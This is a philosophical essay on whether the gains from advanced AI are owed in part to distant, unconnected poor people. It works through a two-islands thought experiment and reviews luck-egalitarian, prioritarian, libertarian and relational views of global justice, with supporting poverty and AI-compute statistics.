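# Duties to share the benefits of AI with distant, unconnected people who are worse off by chance

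## The question, the people concerned and a case to test it on

Advanced artificial intelligence may make some people very rich, and fairly soon. The firms and computers behind it are mostly in the United States and China. Most of the world's poorest people live elsewhere, chiefly in sub-Saharan Africa, and they had no say in being born there. Do those who gain from AI owe them a share? This is a new version of an old question in political philosophy, usually discussed as global justice, about what, if anything, people in rich countries owe to people in poor ones whom they have never met or harmed.

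Philosophers who think the rich owe something disagree about why. Some point to the unfairness of luck, others to trade and shared institutions, respect for persons, how little it would cost to help, or promises the rich have made. In practice, a rich country and a poor one usually trade, belong to the same international bodies and have some history with each other, so someone who feels sure that the rich country should share may not know which of these facts the feeling depends on. An imagined case helps because we can leave out all of these facts and then add them back one at a time.

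### Two islands

Suppose two islands, A and B, have equal populations and have never had contact. Income per head is 100 on A and 10 on B. Then a lucky find lets the people of A build advanced AI, and their income per head rises to 1,000 while B's stays at 10. Later, the people of A learn that B exists and that they can send goods there. What do they owe the people of B?

A gained without taking anything from B, whose people are exactly as poor as before. But the income gap has grown from ten to one to a hundred to one, and A can now narrow it with a smaller share of its income. Doubling income on B would cost each person on A 10 on average, which was a tenth of A's old income and is a hundredth of its new one. Full equality would put both islands at 505, which would cost A almost half of what it now has and still leave it five times as rich as it was before the find. A reason that supports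 the small transfer may be far too weak to justify the large one.

The case doesn't specify whether 10 is enough to eat properly and see a doctor, which matters for arguments based on need. It also doesn't specify how A's people divide the 1,000 among themselves.

Until the people on A learned of B, they could not have helped, so they failed in no duty, though one might still call the gap unfair. Afterwards they know about B and can help, but the two islands are still unconnected. Two groups are unconnected when they do not trade, share institutions, contribute to each other's output or affect each other, and all of that is still true when the people on A have to decide whether to help. If the ability to help were itself a connection, nobody could ever help an unconnected person, and the case could not test whether there is a duty to do so.

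### Luck, justice and beneficence

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin divided luck into two kinds. *Option luck* is the outcome of a gamble that a person chose to take and could have declined, such as buying a lottery ticket or staking a year's savings on one crop. *Brute luck* is good or bad fortune that does not result from such a gamble. Examples include a childhood illness and the island where someone is born.

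B's people have had bad brute luck, but A's people are harder to classify. They were all born on A by brute luck, but if some of them spent years looking for the find and could easily have found nothing, part of their fortune is option luck, and many people would think that strengthens their claim to it.

"Owe" can also mean more than one thing. A *duty of justice* is a duty to give people what they have a claim to. If A has this duty and shares nothing, it wrongs the people of B, and on many views a third party could force A to share, much as a court forces a debtor to pay. A *duty of beneficence* is a duty to help others because it does them good, and most philosophers think it leaves the giver some choice of whom to help, when and how much. If A has only this duty and keeps everything, its people act badly, but nobody on B has a claim to a particular sum.

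A second distinction, independent of the first, is between perfect and imperfect duties. A *perfect duty* specifies what a person must do and for whom, such as repaying a particular loan or keeping a particular promise. An *imperfect duty* is just as binding but leaves some choice in how to fulfil it. Suppose a third island, C, lies in the same sea and is as poor as B, and A can supply only one of them. If A's duty is imperfect, A may choose C without giving B grounds for complaint.

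Duties of justice are often perfect and duties of beneficence usually imperfect, but a duty of justice can also be imperfect. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, treat human rights as basic entitlements, which is the language of justice. They add that if the duty to meet people's rights to food or health care falls on everyone directly, it is a stringent but imperfect duty, which leaves people discretion over how to carry it out.

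### What A could send

A could share money, access to its AI systems, or the things those systems help to make, such as medicines. These differ in how much they cost A. If A gives B money, A has that much less. Access is cheaper, at least once A has built the system, though serving more people takes more computers and electricity. A can share the recipe for a medicine at almost no cost, but someone still has to produce the doses.

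Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two older inventions that show how much sharing a design can matter. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in a difficult birth. They hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors adopted forceps only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device of his own. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its patent on the three-point seat belt, invented by its engineer Nils Bohlin, without paying royalties. Estimates of the lives saved by the belt in the United States alone range from 250,000 to 350,000.

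The three kinds of benefit also differ in what the receiver needs to benefit from them. Money is useful almost anywhere there is something to buy. Access to an AI system is little use to a person without electricity or an internet connection. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) puts internet use at 93% of people in high-income countries, 54% in lower-middle-income countries and 27% in low-income ones. Middle- and low-income countries together hold only 23% of the world's data center capacity, though they may not need much more than that to begin with. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), developing countries can benefit without building the largest models, but importing AI tools will not be enough, since someone has to adapt them to local languages, institutions and data. So if A only gave B a login, it might have shared its AI in name but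 changed very little on B.

### How much birthplace decides

The island case exaggerates real inequality, though less than one might expect. Adjusted for prices, average income is about €125 a day in North America and Oceania and about €10 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. That ratio of roughly thirteen to one is a little wider than the gap between A and B before the find. Education spending differs even more, at about €9,020 per child in North America and Oceania and €220 in sub-Saharan Africa.

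Averages don't show how many people are very poor. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people, one in ten, who live on less than $3.00 a day, again after adjusting for prices. That rate has not changed since 2019. The report also uses a line of $8.30 a day, and 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live below it. Grants aimed at reducing poverty fell by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, to $19.1 billion, which the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* (2026) puts at 0.02% of the donor countries' national income.

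Child deaths are perhaps the plainest evidence of brute luck, because children under five do not choose the risks they face. In *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality*, Sharrow, Hug and colleagues (2026) estimate for the United Nations that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, most of them from preventable or treatable causes. In sub-Saharan Africa, 71.6 of every 1,000 children born die before that age, compared with 3.8 in Australia and New Zealand. The rate in the worst country is 57 times the rate in the best. The same researchers project 27.3 million such deaths from 2025 to 2030 on current trends, and 9.9 million if every country had the average death rate of rich countries. The difference of 17.4 million deaths is one measure of how much a child's survival depends on where they are born.

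Milanovic, in *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), tested how well people's incomes can be predicted from their country alone. He took household surveys from 118 countries for around 2008 and divided each country's population into a hundred groups from poorest to richest. Country accounted for almost three quarters of the variation in income between these groups when every country counted equally, and for about two thirds when larger countries counted for more. Fewer than 3% of people lived outside the country of their birth, so nearly everyone lived in a country they had not chosen.

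Effort may still make a large difference within a country, and the calculation does not separate the effects of a country's institutions, history and geography. The figures are also old. Differences between countries made up about 70% of global inequality in 2000, but Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026), in *The present and future of global inequality*, find that the share has fallen steadily as China, India and others grew, and they expect inequality within countries to make up more than half by the mid-2030s. Average consumption in India was a sixteenth of the American level in 2000 and is an eighth today. Poor people in some of the poorest African countries, and in Afghanistan, Yemen and Haiti, have seen little of this growth. So birthplace probably matters less than it did for humanity as a whole, but it is not clear that it matters less for the people whose position is most like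 B's.

### Who holds the gains so far

Good figures on who earns the profits from AI are scarce, but it is fairly clear who owns the computing power. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put about three quarters of the capacity of the world's large clusters of AI chips in the United States as of May 2025 and 15% in China, which left about a tenth for all other countries. China is a distant second. For example, Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's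 *AI data centers*.

Computing power is only a rough guide to profit, and profit is only part of the gain, since people who use a cheap AI service also benefit. But ownership matters most for a question about sharing a windfall, and it is more concentrated than country-level figures suggest. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues observe that about half a million people, each with more than $30 million in assets, dominate the ownership of AI businesses. Many of their compatriots may lose from the technology. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. The people in A who own the windfall are therefore likely to be a small part of A's population.

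B might also do better than the case assumes. The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that their governments close the gaps in power supply, connectivity, skills and institutions. Closing those gaps would be difficult. The assumption that B's income stays at 10 is meant to sharpen the moral question and is not a forecast.

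### The Central Claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh published the boldest recent answer to the question in July 2026. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which would be among the first to bear the duty if he and Kasirzadeh are right. Their "Central Claim" is that advanced technologies "belong to the world", meaning that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use".

In that sentence, *everyone* includes people who contributed nothing direct to the technology. *Materially* means that people must receive goods or services they are in a position to enjoy, so B's unusable login would not count. An opportunity alone, or the absence of interference, is not enough, and a say in how society governs the technology is a separate matter. *Advanced technologies* are those, such as steam engines and electricity, that transform many aspects of life and can be expected to create enormous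 value if people distribute and use them well. If AI did not meet this definition, the Central Claim might not apply to it.

The thesis is weaker than the phrase "belong to the world" may suggest. It rules out inventors and investors keeping the benefit exclusively for themselves, but it does not require equal shares and allows them to receive more than others. It also leaves open whether the benefit is shared through free access, ordinary markets, public provision or money.

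Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for it:

- *Human rights.* People have a right to essential goods such as food, health care and education, and so have a claim to a technology where it is necessary, or the best feasible means, for securing them.
- *Beneficence.* Those who can do something extraordinarily good for others at little cost to themselves ought to do it.
- *Circumstances of birth.* It is unfair that birthplace shapes people's prospects so heavily, and those with abundant good fortune have a responsibility to help put that right.
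- *The tree of knowledge.* Inventors draw on a stock of knowledge that people built up over centuries, and on the work of countless people today, and they owe something in return.
- *Global economic institutions.* The world economy binds nearly everyone under rules that are often unjust, and those with the power to correct the results should use it.

The Central Claim is about what people have a *claim* to, but the argument from beneficence directly shows only what the holders of a technology ought to do. Showing that B has a claim takes a further step, and a person could accept the argument without taking that step.

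Three of the five arguments, those from human rights, beneficence and circumstances of birth, apply to the islands because they need no connection between giver and receiver. They rest on facts about B's people, or about what A can do for them, that hold whether or not the islands have ever traded. The other two arguments don't apply, because B's people share no economic rules with A and added nothing to the knowledge behind A's find. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that someone might doubt whether certain people contributed, including the inhabitants of remote island communities. One of their replies is that nobody can trace who contributed what to modern science, so the practical course is to let everyone benefit. That is reasonable for the actual world, where almost no one is as cut off as B, but it doesn't apply to B, whose contribution is known to be zero.

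The three remaining arguments would not all still apply if the numbers changed. Suppose B's income rose from 10 to 500 while A's stayed at 1,000. If 500 is plenty to live on, the argument from human rights would no longer require a transfer. Beneficence would still favour one, but less strongly, because an extra 10 would do a person on B much less good. The gap itself would still be objectionable only on the argument from circumstances of birth, since B's people would remain worse off through no fault or choice of their own.

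## Whether bad luck gives a claim on people one has never met

Even if the people of B had 500 each and lacked nothing they needed, many people would call the gap between the islands unfair, because nobody on B did anything to end up on the poorer one. *Luck egalitarians* agree, because they think it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. If luck egalitarians are right, B's people have a complaint even though A's people never traded with them or harmed them. But it isn't yet clear that they have a complaint against A's people.

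### What luck egalitarians believe

The reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. Some people are worse off than others.
2. Part of the difference comes from people's own choices and part from brute luck.
3. The part that comes from brute luck is unfair.
4. Someone therefore has a reason to reduce it.

Larry Temkin's *Inequality* (1993) gives the usual statement of step 3, which is that it is bad, because it is unfair, when some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. This evaluates a state of affairs without prescribing any action. G. A. Cohen's version is closer to step 4. He suggests, in a passage quoted in Derek Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997), that the purpose of egalitarianism is "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage", where disadvantage means being worse off than other people. If B's income doubled and A stayed far ahead, B's people would still be disadvantaged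 in this sense. Richard Arneson argued for equal *opportunity* for welfare, under which inequality between two people who start with the same prospects isn't unfair if their own choices explain it.

They also disagree about what to compare in step 1. Dworkin compared people's resources, Arneson their welfare, and Cohen a mixture of the two. If B's people had learned to be content with very little, the gap in welfare might be small even if the gap in income was still a hundred to one. The choice of measure matters less in real cases of poverty, because poor people tend to have worse health and shorter lives as well as less money.

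Step 2 raises a problem about families. According to *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026), many of a child's advantages come neither from choice nor from brute luck but from parents favouring their own children, which most of us think is permissible. On Dworkin's definition, though, these advantages are brute luck for the child, who chose neither its parents nor its island. The problem is that removing them might damage something valuable in family life. When parents on A spend their new wealth on their children's schooling, they widen the gap with the children of B. A luck egalitarian has to stop them or accept some unfairness for the sake of family life, and most would probably accept some.

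### The argument from circumstances of birth

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply this view to technology. They start from Plato's Story of Er, in which souls draw lots for the lives they will be born into. Plato thought a wise person could live well even after a bad draw, but they doubt this is true of the actual world, where many children die before they grow up. They also cite the data scientist Max Roser, who observes that in a country with an output of less than $1,000 per person, it is almost impossible to earn the average income of a rich country.

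These differences are unfair by Temkin's principle, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that unfairness *sometimes* gives more fortunate people a responsibility to help put it right. Sharing the benefits of technology is one way to meet this responsibility, since access to major technologies greatly affects a country's growth and its people's opportunities.

The argument doesn't depend on how the inequality came about, and it gets stronger as the gap widens, so A's find strengthens it.

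One objection is that the argument supports sharing wealth in general, and it is not obvious why technology should be special. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology shapes what people can do for a long time afterwards, and that the large transfers of money that might achieve the same thing are not happening. The responsibility may therefore pass to whoever controls the technology. This is a reasonable reply where governments fail to make those transfers, but in the island example A could simply send money. The argument gives B's people a claim to be less badly off, and a claim to AI only if AI is the best way to achieve that.

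A more serious objection is that something can be unfair without anyone having a responsibility to fix it. Some people think that duties arise only when we have wronged somebody or share institutions with them. Others think a duty is something a third party may enforce, and doubt that bad luck is enough to justify enforcement. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that defenders of the argument can insist that unfairness does create a responsibility, since we all have weighty reasons to prefer fairer outcomes and ordinary people take fairness seriously. They then point out that birthplace need not be the only source of the responsibility, and turn to the injustice of the world economy. That second argument doesn't apply to B, so for B everything depends on whether the first is enough.

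### From unfair to owed

Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?*, which his 1997 paper condenses, separates two easily confused conclusions. An inequality with an arbitrary cause may have no justification, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to remove it. Showing that an advantage is arbitrary "only clears the decks". If there is some reason to redistribute, the people who are better off can't object on principle, but someone still has to supply that reason, and it need not favour equality. A utilitarian could agree that the better-off have no special right to what they have, and then give it to whoever would benefit most.

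Parfit also divides egalitarians into two groups. *Telic* egalitarians (short for "teleological") think that inequality is bad in itself, so a world with less of it is in one way better. *Deontic* egalitarians think that we should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, usually that people have a right to equal treatment, and not because inequality makes the world worse. On their view, injustice lies in how people treat one another, and an inequality that nobody caused and nobody can change is not unjust.

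For a telic egalitarian, if an outcome is bad, anyone who can improve it has a reason to do so, and those who object to redistribution need to supply a reason against it. Sometimes there is one, as when killing one person would save several, which many people think is wrong even if more deaths would be a worse outcome. Parfit sees no such objection when the wind blows manna into some people's laps, because taking the extra and sharing it out doesn't injure them or use them as a means.

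This gives A a reason to share, but B's people wanted a claim to a share. A's reason is to improve the world, so any other rich island within reach would have it too. It also competes with A's reasons to improve the world in other ways. If A does something else that is equally good, it has not wronged B. So a telic egalitarian can explain why A should help, but needs a further premise to explain why B can demand help.

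Deontic egalitarians are directly concerned with what people can demand, but they find it harder to show that B has a claim. Parfit imagines someone who is about to hand out some goods in equal shares when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. Should she collect them and start again? If she wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, she has nothing to correct, because nobody chose the unequal result. If she had an independent standard for how much each person should end up with, she might try to restore it, but she might equally believe only that *when* we distribute, we should distribute equally. A's lucky find is a lot like the wind scattering the goods, because nobody chose to give it to A rather than B.

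Parfit describes a deontic view that would support B's claim. On this view, people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a special claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be lowered to theirs. But this is more or less the conclusion we were trying to reach, so it gives that conclusion little independent support. Many deontic egalitarians base claims to equal shares on goods that people have produced together, and B's people have produced nothing with A's.

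### The Divided World

To test whether people think inequality is bad in itself, Parfit removes every other reason they might object to it. In his Divided World, the two halves of humanity don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. The numbers measure how well off people are, not how much money they have, so a rise from 99 to 100 is as large a benefit as a rise from 9 to 10.

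The average is 150 in the unequal world and 145 in the equal one, but someone might still prefer the equal world. A telic egalitarian can say that the inequality is bad in itself, and bad enough to outweigh the loss of five points on average. Envy, conflict and domination can't explain the preference, because the two halves don't know about each other. A deontic egalitarian has no complaint about the unequal world, since neither half produced the gap or deliberately kept it in place.

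The philosopher Richard Norman said that he did not know how to judge the case without its social context. Parfit replied that we can obviously make some judgements of this kind. For example, a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200 is better than one with half at 100 and half at 50, and worse than one with everyone at 200. But in each of these comparisons, one world is better for half of the people and worse for nobody, so we can rank them without any opinion about inequality. Parfit's examples therefore do not seem to answer Norman's doubt about the original case.

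In the islands case, unlike in the Divided World, A's people have found out about B. This makes it possible for them to have a duty to share, but another premise is needed to show that they do. A deontic egalitarian might say that the injustice starts with the discovery, because from then on A's people keep the gap in place, at least in the sense that they could narrow it and don't. But keeping what one has is wrong only if one ought to have shared it, so this argument assumes the duty it is supposed to establish.

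### Incas, aliens and the effects of inequality

Parfit accepts that if inequality is bad in itself, as telic egalitarians believe, it should be bad wherever and whenever it occurs. We should then regret the gap between our own lives and those of Inca peasants or Stone Age hunters. Many people find that hard to believe. They could say that inequality is bad in itself only between people who have something to do with each other. Parfit thinks it would be a strange coincidence if inequality were bad in itself only where it also has its usual bad effects. These people more likely object to the effects than to the inequality itself.

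O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, accepts that he objects to inequality because of its effects. Inequality marks some people as inferior, gives others power over them, weakens their self-respect, makes them servile and damages fellow feeling. O'Neill thinks these effects are bad because they prevent people from living together as equals, and that this explains why equality matters better than valuing equal shares for their own sake does. None of these effects can occur between groups that cannot interact. So in the Divided World, equality gives us no reason to prefer 145 each. Likewise, the lives of Inca peasants were bad because they suffered, and we can regret their suffering without comparing them to ourselves.

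O'Neill adds that things would be different if we stood in some social relation to the Incas or could send them goods. The social relation clearly fits his account, but it is less clear why the ability to send goods should matter, since it does not by itself make anyone servile or inferior. Perhaps it matters only because we could then reduce their poverty, which is a reason to help them but not one based on equality.

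Shlomi Segall defends the telic view in *Incas and Aliens* (2016). He separates the complaint that there is no good reason to think inequality is bad from the complaint that the telic view has odd consequences, such as having to regret inequality between us and the Incas or worse-off aliens on another planet. Odd consequences are weaker evidence, because they may seem odd for another reason. Nobody can do anything for the Incas or for aliens beyond our reach, and we may be taking our inability to help as a sign that the inequality isn't bad.

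We can test this explanation by bringing the aliens within reach. If they are starving, nearly everyone will think that we now have a reason to help, but their hunger would explain that as well as Segall's view does. Suppose instead that the aliens live very well and we live even better. A telic egalitarian must say that this is unfair and that we have some reason to send them things. Some people would agree. Others will feel that there was never anything to regret, and an argument about unreachable planets seems unlikely to change their minds.

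### Levelling down

The best-known objection to telic egalitarianism concerns cases where inequality disappears only because the better-off lose what they have. Suppose a storm destroys everything A has, so that its people fall from 1,000 to 10. The islands are now equal, but nobody on B has gained anything and everyone on A is much poorer. If inequality is bad in itself, the storm has made the world better in one respect. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection, and his harshest example is blinding everyone who can see so that nobody is better off than the blind.

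Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everybody is. He doesn't think we should blind anyone, because "Equality is not all that matters." The storm removes an unfairness, but the enormous harm it does matters far more.

Equality can still count for more than a tie-breaker on this view. Parfit describes a moderate egalitarian who thinks that moving from a world where everyone is at 100 to one where half are at 100 and half are at 200 is an improvement, because the gain outweighs the unfairness. The same person can think that moving instead to a world where half are at 70 and half are at 200 makes things worse, although it raises the average to 135. So a moderate egalitarian can welcome A's find, which left B as well off as before, and still object strongly to a find that made B slightly worse off.

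But the objection does not depend on egalitarians recommending the storm. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, argues that we should reject a theory if it gives implausible accounts of *what* makes outcomes better or worse, even when its overall verdicts are plausible. He also considers the suggestion that inequality is bad for the people who are worse off, which would mean that the storm benefited B. That would imply that Europeans before Columbus were worse off if there happened to be richer people in America, and that their lives would have improved if those Americans had become poorer. Parfit thinks this conception of well-being is mistaken. He thinks the objection to egalitarianism has considerable force but isn't decisive.

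O'Neill thinks the levelling down objection has much less force than that. In almost any real society, a move towards equality does somebody some good, for example by ending servility, and it's reasonable to count that as an improvement even if everyone ends up poorer. He then imagines a society with a ruling class at 150 and a subject class at 100 that becomes one where everybody is at 75 and two groups take turns oppressing each other. O'Neill sees nothing good in this equality. A telic egalitarian, who believes inequality is bad in itself, has to see something good in it, which O'Neill finds unintelligible. But he thinks the fault lies with the telic egalitarian's belief. Levelling down should not bother us if we have a good reason to hold that belief, so the fact that it does bother us would suggest that we probably never had one.

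The economist Subramanian (2011), in *Are egalitarians really vulnerable to the Levelling-Down Objection and the Divided World Example?*, tries to keep the telic view and avoid the objection. His egalitarian makes only two kinds of comparison. She ranks the more equal of two worlds higher when their total well-being is the same, and the richer one higher when both are perfectly equal. She has no opinion on whether 10 each is in any way better than 10 and 100, because the totals differ. She can still judge the Divided World by comparing both of its outcomes with a third, 150 each. She strongly prefers 150 each to 100 and 200, but only mildly prefers it to 145 each, so she prefers 145 each to 100 and 200.

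This argument is ingenious, but it probably proves too much. The route through 150 works by weighing a large gain in equality against a small loss in the total. Someone could take the same route from 10 and 100 to 10 each, by way of 55 each, and also find a gain in equality, though with a much larger loss in the total. Subramanian's egalitarian can reject that route, but she needs to explain why she accepts it only in the first case.

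### Giving priority to people who are worse off

Parfit offers a different explanation of why someone might prefer 145 each. On what he calls the *priority view*, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike egalitarianism, this view does not depend on comparing people with one another. Parfit gives the example of people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe because of the altitude and would do so even if nobody were lower down. In the same way, helping a person at 10 is urgent because 10 is very low, whether or not someone else has 1,000.

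The priority view therefore avoids levelling down, since a storm that benefits nobody is in no way good. It also applies to strangers, because the urgency of helping them depends only on how they are doing. The familiar point that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one is about how much benefit the dollar produces. Prioritarians, who hold the priority view, add that the benefit itself counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

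Whether giving more weight to benefits for worse-off people favours the equal world in Parfit's comparison depends on how much more weight they get, and Parfit doesn't give a formula. One simple test is to replace each person's level with its square root or its logarithm and then take the average. Both rise more slowly as people become better off, and the logarithm gives more priority to those at the bottom. In the unequal world, the square roots of 100 and 200 are 10 and 14.14, which average 12.07. This is slightly higher than the equal world's 12.04, the square root of 145.

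| Weighting | Half at 100, half at 200 | Everyone at 145 | Better world | Equal level that would tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 150 | 145 | Unequal | 150 |
| Square root | 12.07 | 12.04 | Unequal, narrowly | 145.7 |
| Natural logarithm | 4.95 | 4.98 | Equal | 141.4 |

Parfit suggests that prioritarians can still prefer the equal world, but this is true only if they give the worse off enough extra weight. If they value each person's well-being by its square root, they should choose the unequal world, though they should choose the equal one if everyone in it had 146. Telic egalitarians have a similar problem in deciding how much well-being a given reduction in inequality is worth, and Parfit admits that neither view gives an exact answer.

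O'Neill thinks we can accept both the priority view and his own reasons for equality. He could then prefer that everyone in the Divided World have 145 without saying that the inequality there was bad. This seems right, so preferring the equal world is weak evidence for the telic view.

### Ten Robinson Crusoes

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a case closer to A and B than the Divided World is. Ten Robinson Crusoes have each worked alone for two years on separate islands. They discover one another through radio transmitters left there twenty years earlier and learn how unequal their holdings are. They can send goods between islands. The question is whether those with less have a claim on those with more.

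Nozick was arguing against John Rawls, who had described justice as a way of dividing the benefits of social cooperation. Nozick asks whether this means dividing everything people produce by cooperating, or only the extra beyond what they would have produced separately. The Crusoes don't cooperate, so there is no extra. If problems of justice arose only from cooperation, none of them would have a claim of justice on the others.

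Nozick thinks the poorest Crusoe might make claims on the others, but that these would have no merit, because each Crusoe is clearly entitled to what he got by his own efforts. The poorest might point to his need, to the natural poverty of his island, or to being naturally the least able to look after himself. He might say that nobody deserves these differences and that justice should correct them. Nozick thinks justice does apply to the Crusoes, since it would be unjust for one to steal from another. He considers the case easy for what he sees as the correct theory of justice, which is that people are entitled to whatever they acquired or received fairly.

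An egalitarian can agree that the poorest Crusoe may not take a boat across and help himself, without concluding that the richest owes him nothing, because people can own things and still owe some of them to others. An egalitarian can also question whether it is so clear who is entitled to what. We know who caught which fish, but some of the islands have better fishing. Parfit calls it productive luck when everybody works equally hard and equally well, but some do better because their natural resources are better. If manna had fallen on the richer islands, most egalitarians would want to share it. Parfit doubts that unequal natural resources become irrelevant because everyone does equal work.

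Nozick would answer that people can be entitled to things they did nothing to deserve, so the dispute becomes one about ownership. The case doesn't settle that dispute, but it shows that the poorest Crusoe has several complaints, some of which may be justified even if others are not. If he is starving, it is hard to believe that the others may ignore his appeals over the radio. If he has plenty and merely fewer luxuries, Nozick's answer is much more plausible. This suggests that much of our sympathy for him comes from his need, and less from the inequality.

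### Anderson's objection

Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is the most influential criticism of luck egalitarianism by an egalitarian. She argued that luck egalitarians are too harsh on people who make bad choices. On their view, a reckless, uninsured driver who lies injured at the roadside seems to have no claim to an ambulance, because he chose the risk. She also thought they insult the people they do help, since a person must accept an official verdict that they are inferior to be compensated for low talent or an unattractive face. Anderson believed that luck egalitarians mistake the point of equality, which is to end oppression and let people live as equals, not to correct the distribution of luck.

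The charge of harshness doesn't apply to B, because nobody is to blame for where they were born. In other cases, a luck egalitarian can borrow Temkin's answer to levelling down and say that fairness isn't the only thing that matters, so leaving the driver at the roadside would be cruel even if it isn't unfair.

Whether the charge of insult holds depends on the kind of bad luck. The Crusoe who asks for help because he is the least capable has to describe himself as inferior. B's people only have to point out that A had the find and they did not, which doesn't imply that they are inferior. If anything, A's people have to make the mildly uncomfortable admission that their wealth isn't a measure of their merit.

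Anderson's account of the point of equality is a more serious challenge to luck egalitarianism. If equality is about how people treat each other when they live together, the people of two islands that have never had contact are neither equal nor unequal in the sense that matters. This is a *relational* view, on which duties of distributive justice arise only between people who stand in a certain relation. A luck egalitarian can accept everything Anderson says about oppression and reply that a distribution can also be unfair in its own right. But this reply only raises the possibility of a second value. It will persuade people who already feel that B's position is unfair.

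### A and B

Telic egalitarians would say that the find made things worse in one respect on the day it happened, before anyone on A had heard of B, because it widened the gap between the islands from 90 to 990. On this view, once people on A can act, they have a reason to keep giving until both islands reach 505, although other considerations may mean they should stop much earlier.

On O'Neill's view, there was nothing to object to before the islands made contact, and whether there is afterwards depends on how they deal with each other. Even a large yearly gift of money from A to B could create the kind of inequality O'Neill objects to, because B may come to depend on it and A's people may start to see themselves as patrons. A could reduce the risk by sending things it can't later take back, such as designs and training.

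For a prioritarian, the find makes A's losses matter less, but it does not strengthen B's case, since B's people are as badly off as before. With logarithmic weights, a unit taken from someone at 1,000 counts for a tenth as much as one taken from someone at 100. If we treat the incomes as levels of well-being, which exaggerates the real difference, the weighted average is the same for 1,000 and 10 as for 100 each. A prioritarian using these weights should therefore prefer 101 on each island, even if four-fifths of the total wealth were lost in the transfer. With square roots, equality would have to leave each island above 302.5, which still allows a loss of two-fifths. These are strong reasons to help, but they apply to anyone at 10, so A could satisfy them by helping a different island, and B's people could not say that A had kept something of theirs.

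Nozick would say that A's people may give B as much as they like and owe it nothing.

A luck egalitarian also has to consider A's luck. If the find washed up on A's beach, A's people can hardly say they earned it. Suppose instead that they spent years searching for it. If B's people had the same chance but preferred to go fishing, their own choice explains why they have less, and most luck egalitarians would no longer object to the inequality, at least until B's next generation grew up. But with a tenth of A's income, B's people may never have been able to afford a search. In that case, A's people took a gamble that B's people couldn't have taken, and B's people are still not to blame for having less.

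Effort can still justify some reward. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may be entitled to a return for their work, but point out how much discovery depends on luck. Penicillin was discovered by chance in a contaminated Petri dish, and X-rays when a fluorescent screen glowed unexpectedly. Even researchers in a well-organised programme can't know in advance which line of work will succeed. If luck weakens a person's claim to keep their gains, the weakest claim belongs to those who became rich without taking part in the search. But if the searchers and their investors own most of the windfall, the people with the most to give also have the best claim to have earned some of it.

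## Which connections create duties, and who lacks them

If bad luck alone doesn't give B's people a claim on A, a connection between the islands might. Philosophers who hold relational views disagree about which connection is needed, and the more demanding the requirement, the fewer people can claim a share of A's windfall.

Hardly any of these philosophers think we may leave a stranger to starve. They ask whether people who can already live decently have a complaint because others have far more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) gives the example of the lost city of Atlantis rising into a world that is already just. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds, which make them much richer than the average person. Relational theorists think the Atlanteans don't have to share their diamonds to make everyone equal, because it seems strange that a just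 world could become unjust merely because its people discover that someone else is doing better.

Simon Caney uses a similar case to reach the opposite conclusion. He imagines two economic systems that know of each other but have no contact, one prosperous and the other extremely poor, and compares a person from each. They have the same talents and needs and work equally hard, yet one has far more, and Caney can find no reason why she is entitled to it. The two cases may support different conclusions because nobody in the Atlantis case is poor. B is like Caney's poor system if its income is 10, but more like the world that Atlantis joins if its income is 500.

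### Sharing a state

The most demanding relational views require people to live under the same state. Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, argues that relative shares matter only among people subject to the same coercive government. A state forces people to pay taxes and respect one another's property, and it must justify this in terms each of them could accept. A citizen who does badly under the law can therefore ask why she should obey rules that leave others with so much more, but a foreigner can't ask this about laws that don't apply to her. Blake still thinks that rich states should help ensure that everyone lives under a decent government.

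Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), adds that a state acts in its citizens' name, so they share responsibility for its laws as well as having to obey them. He says arbitrary inequality is objectionable among "fellow participants in a collective enterprise" of imposing laws by force (quoted in the *Mises Review*). Nagel thinks people who share no state have no duties of justice to one another, only humanitarian duties such as preventing starvation. So A must help B if 10 is too little to eat on, but at 500 B's people would have no complaint.

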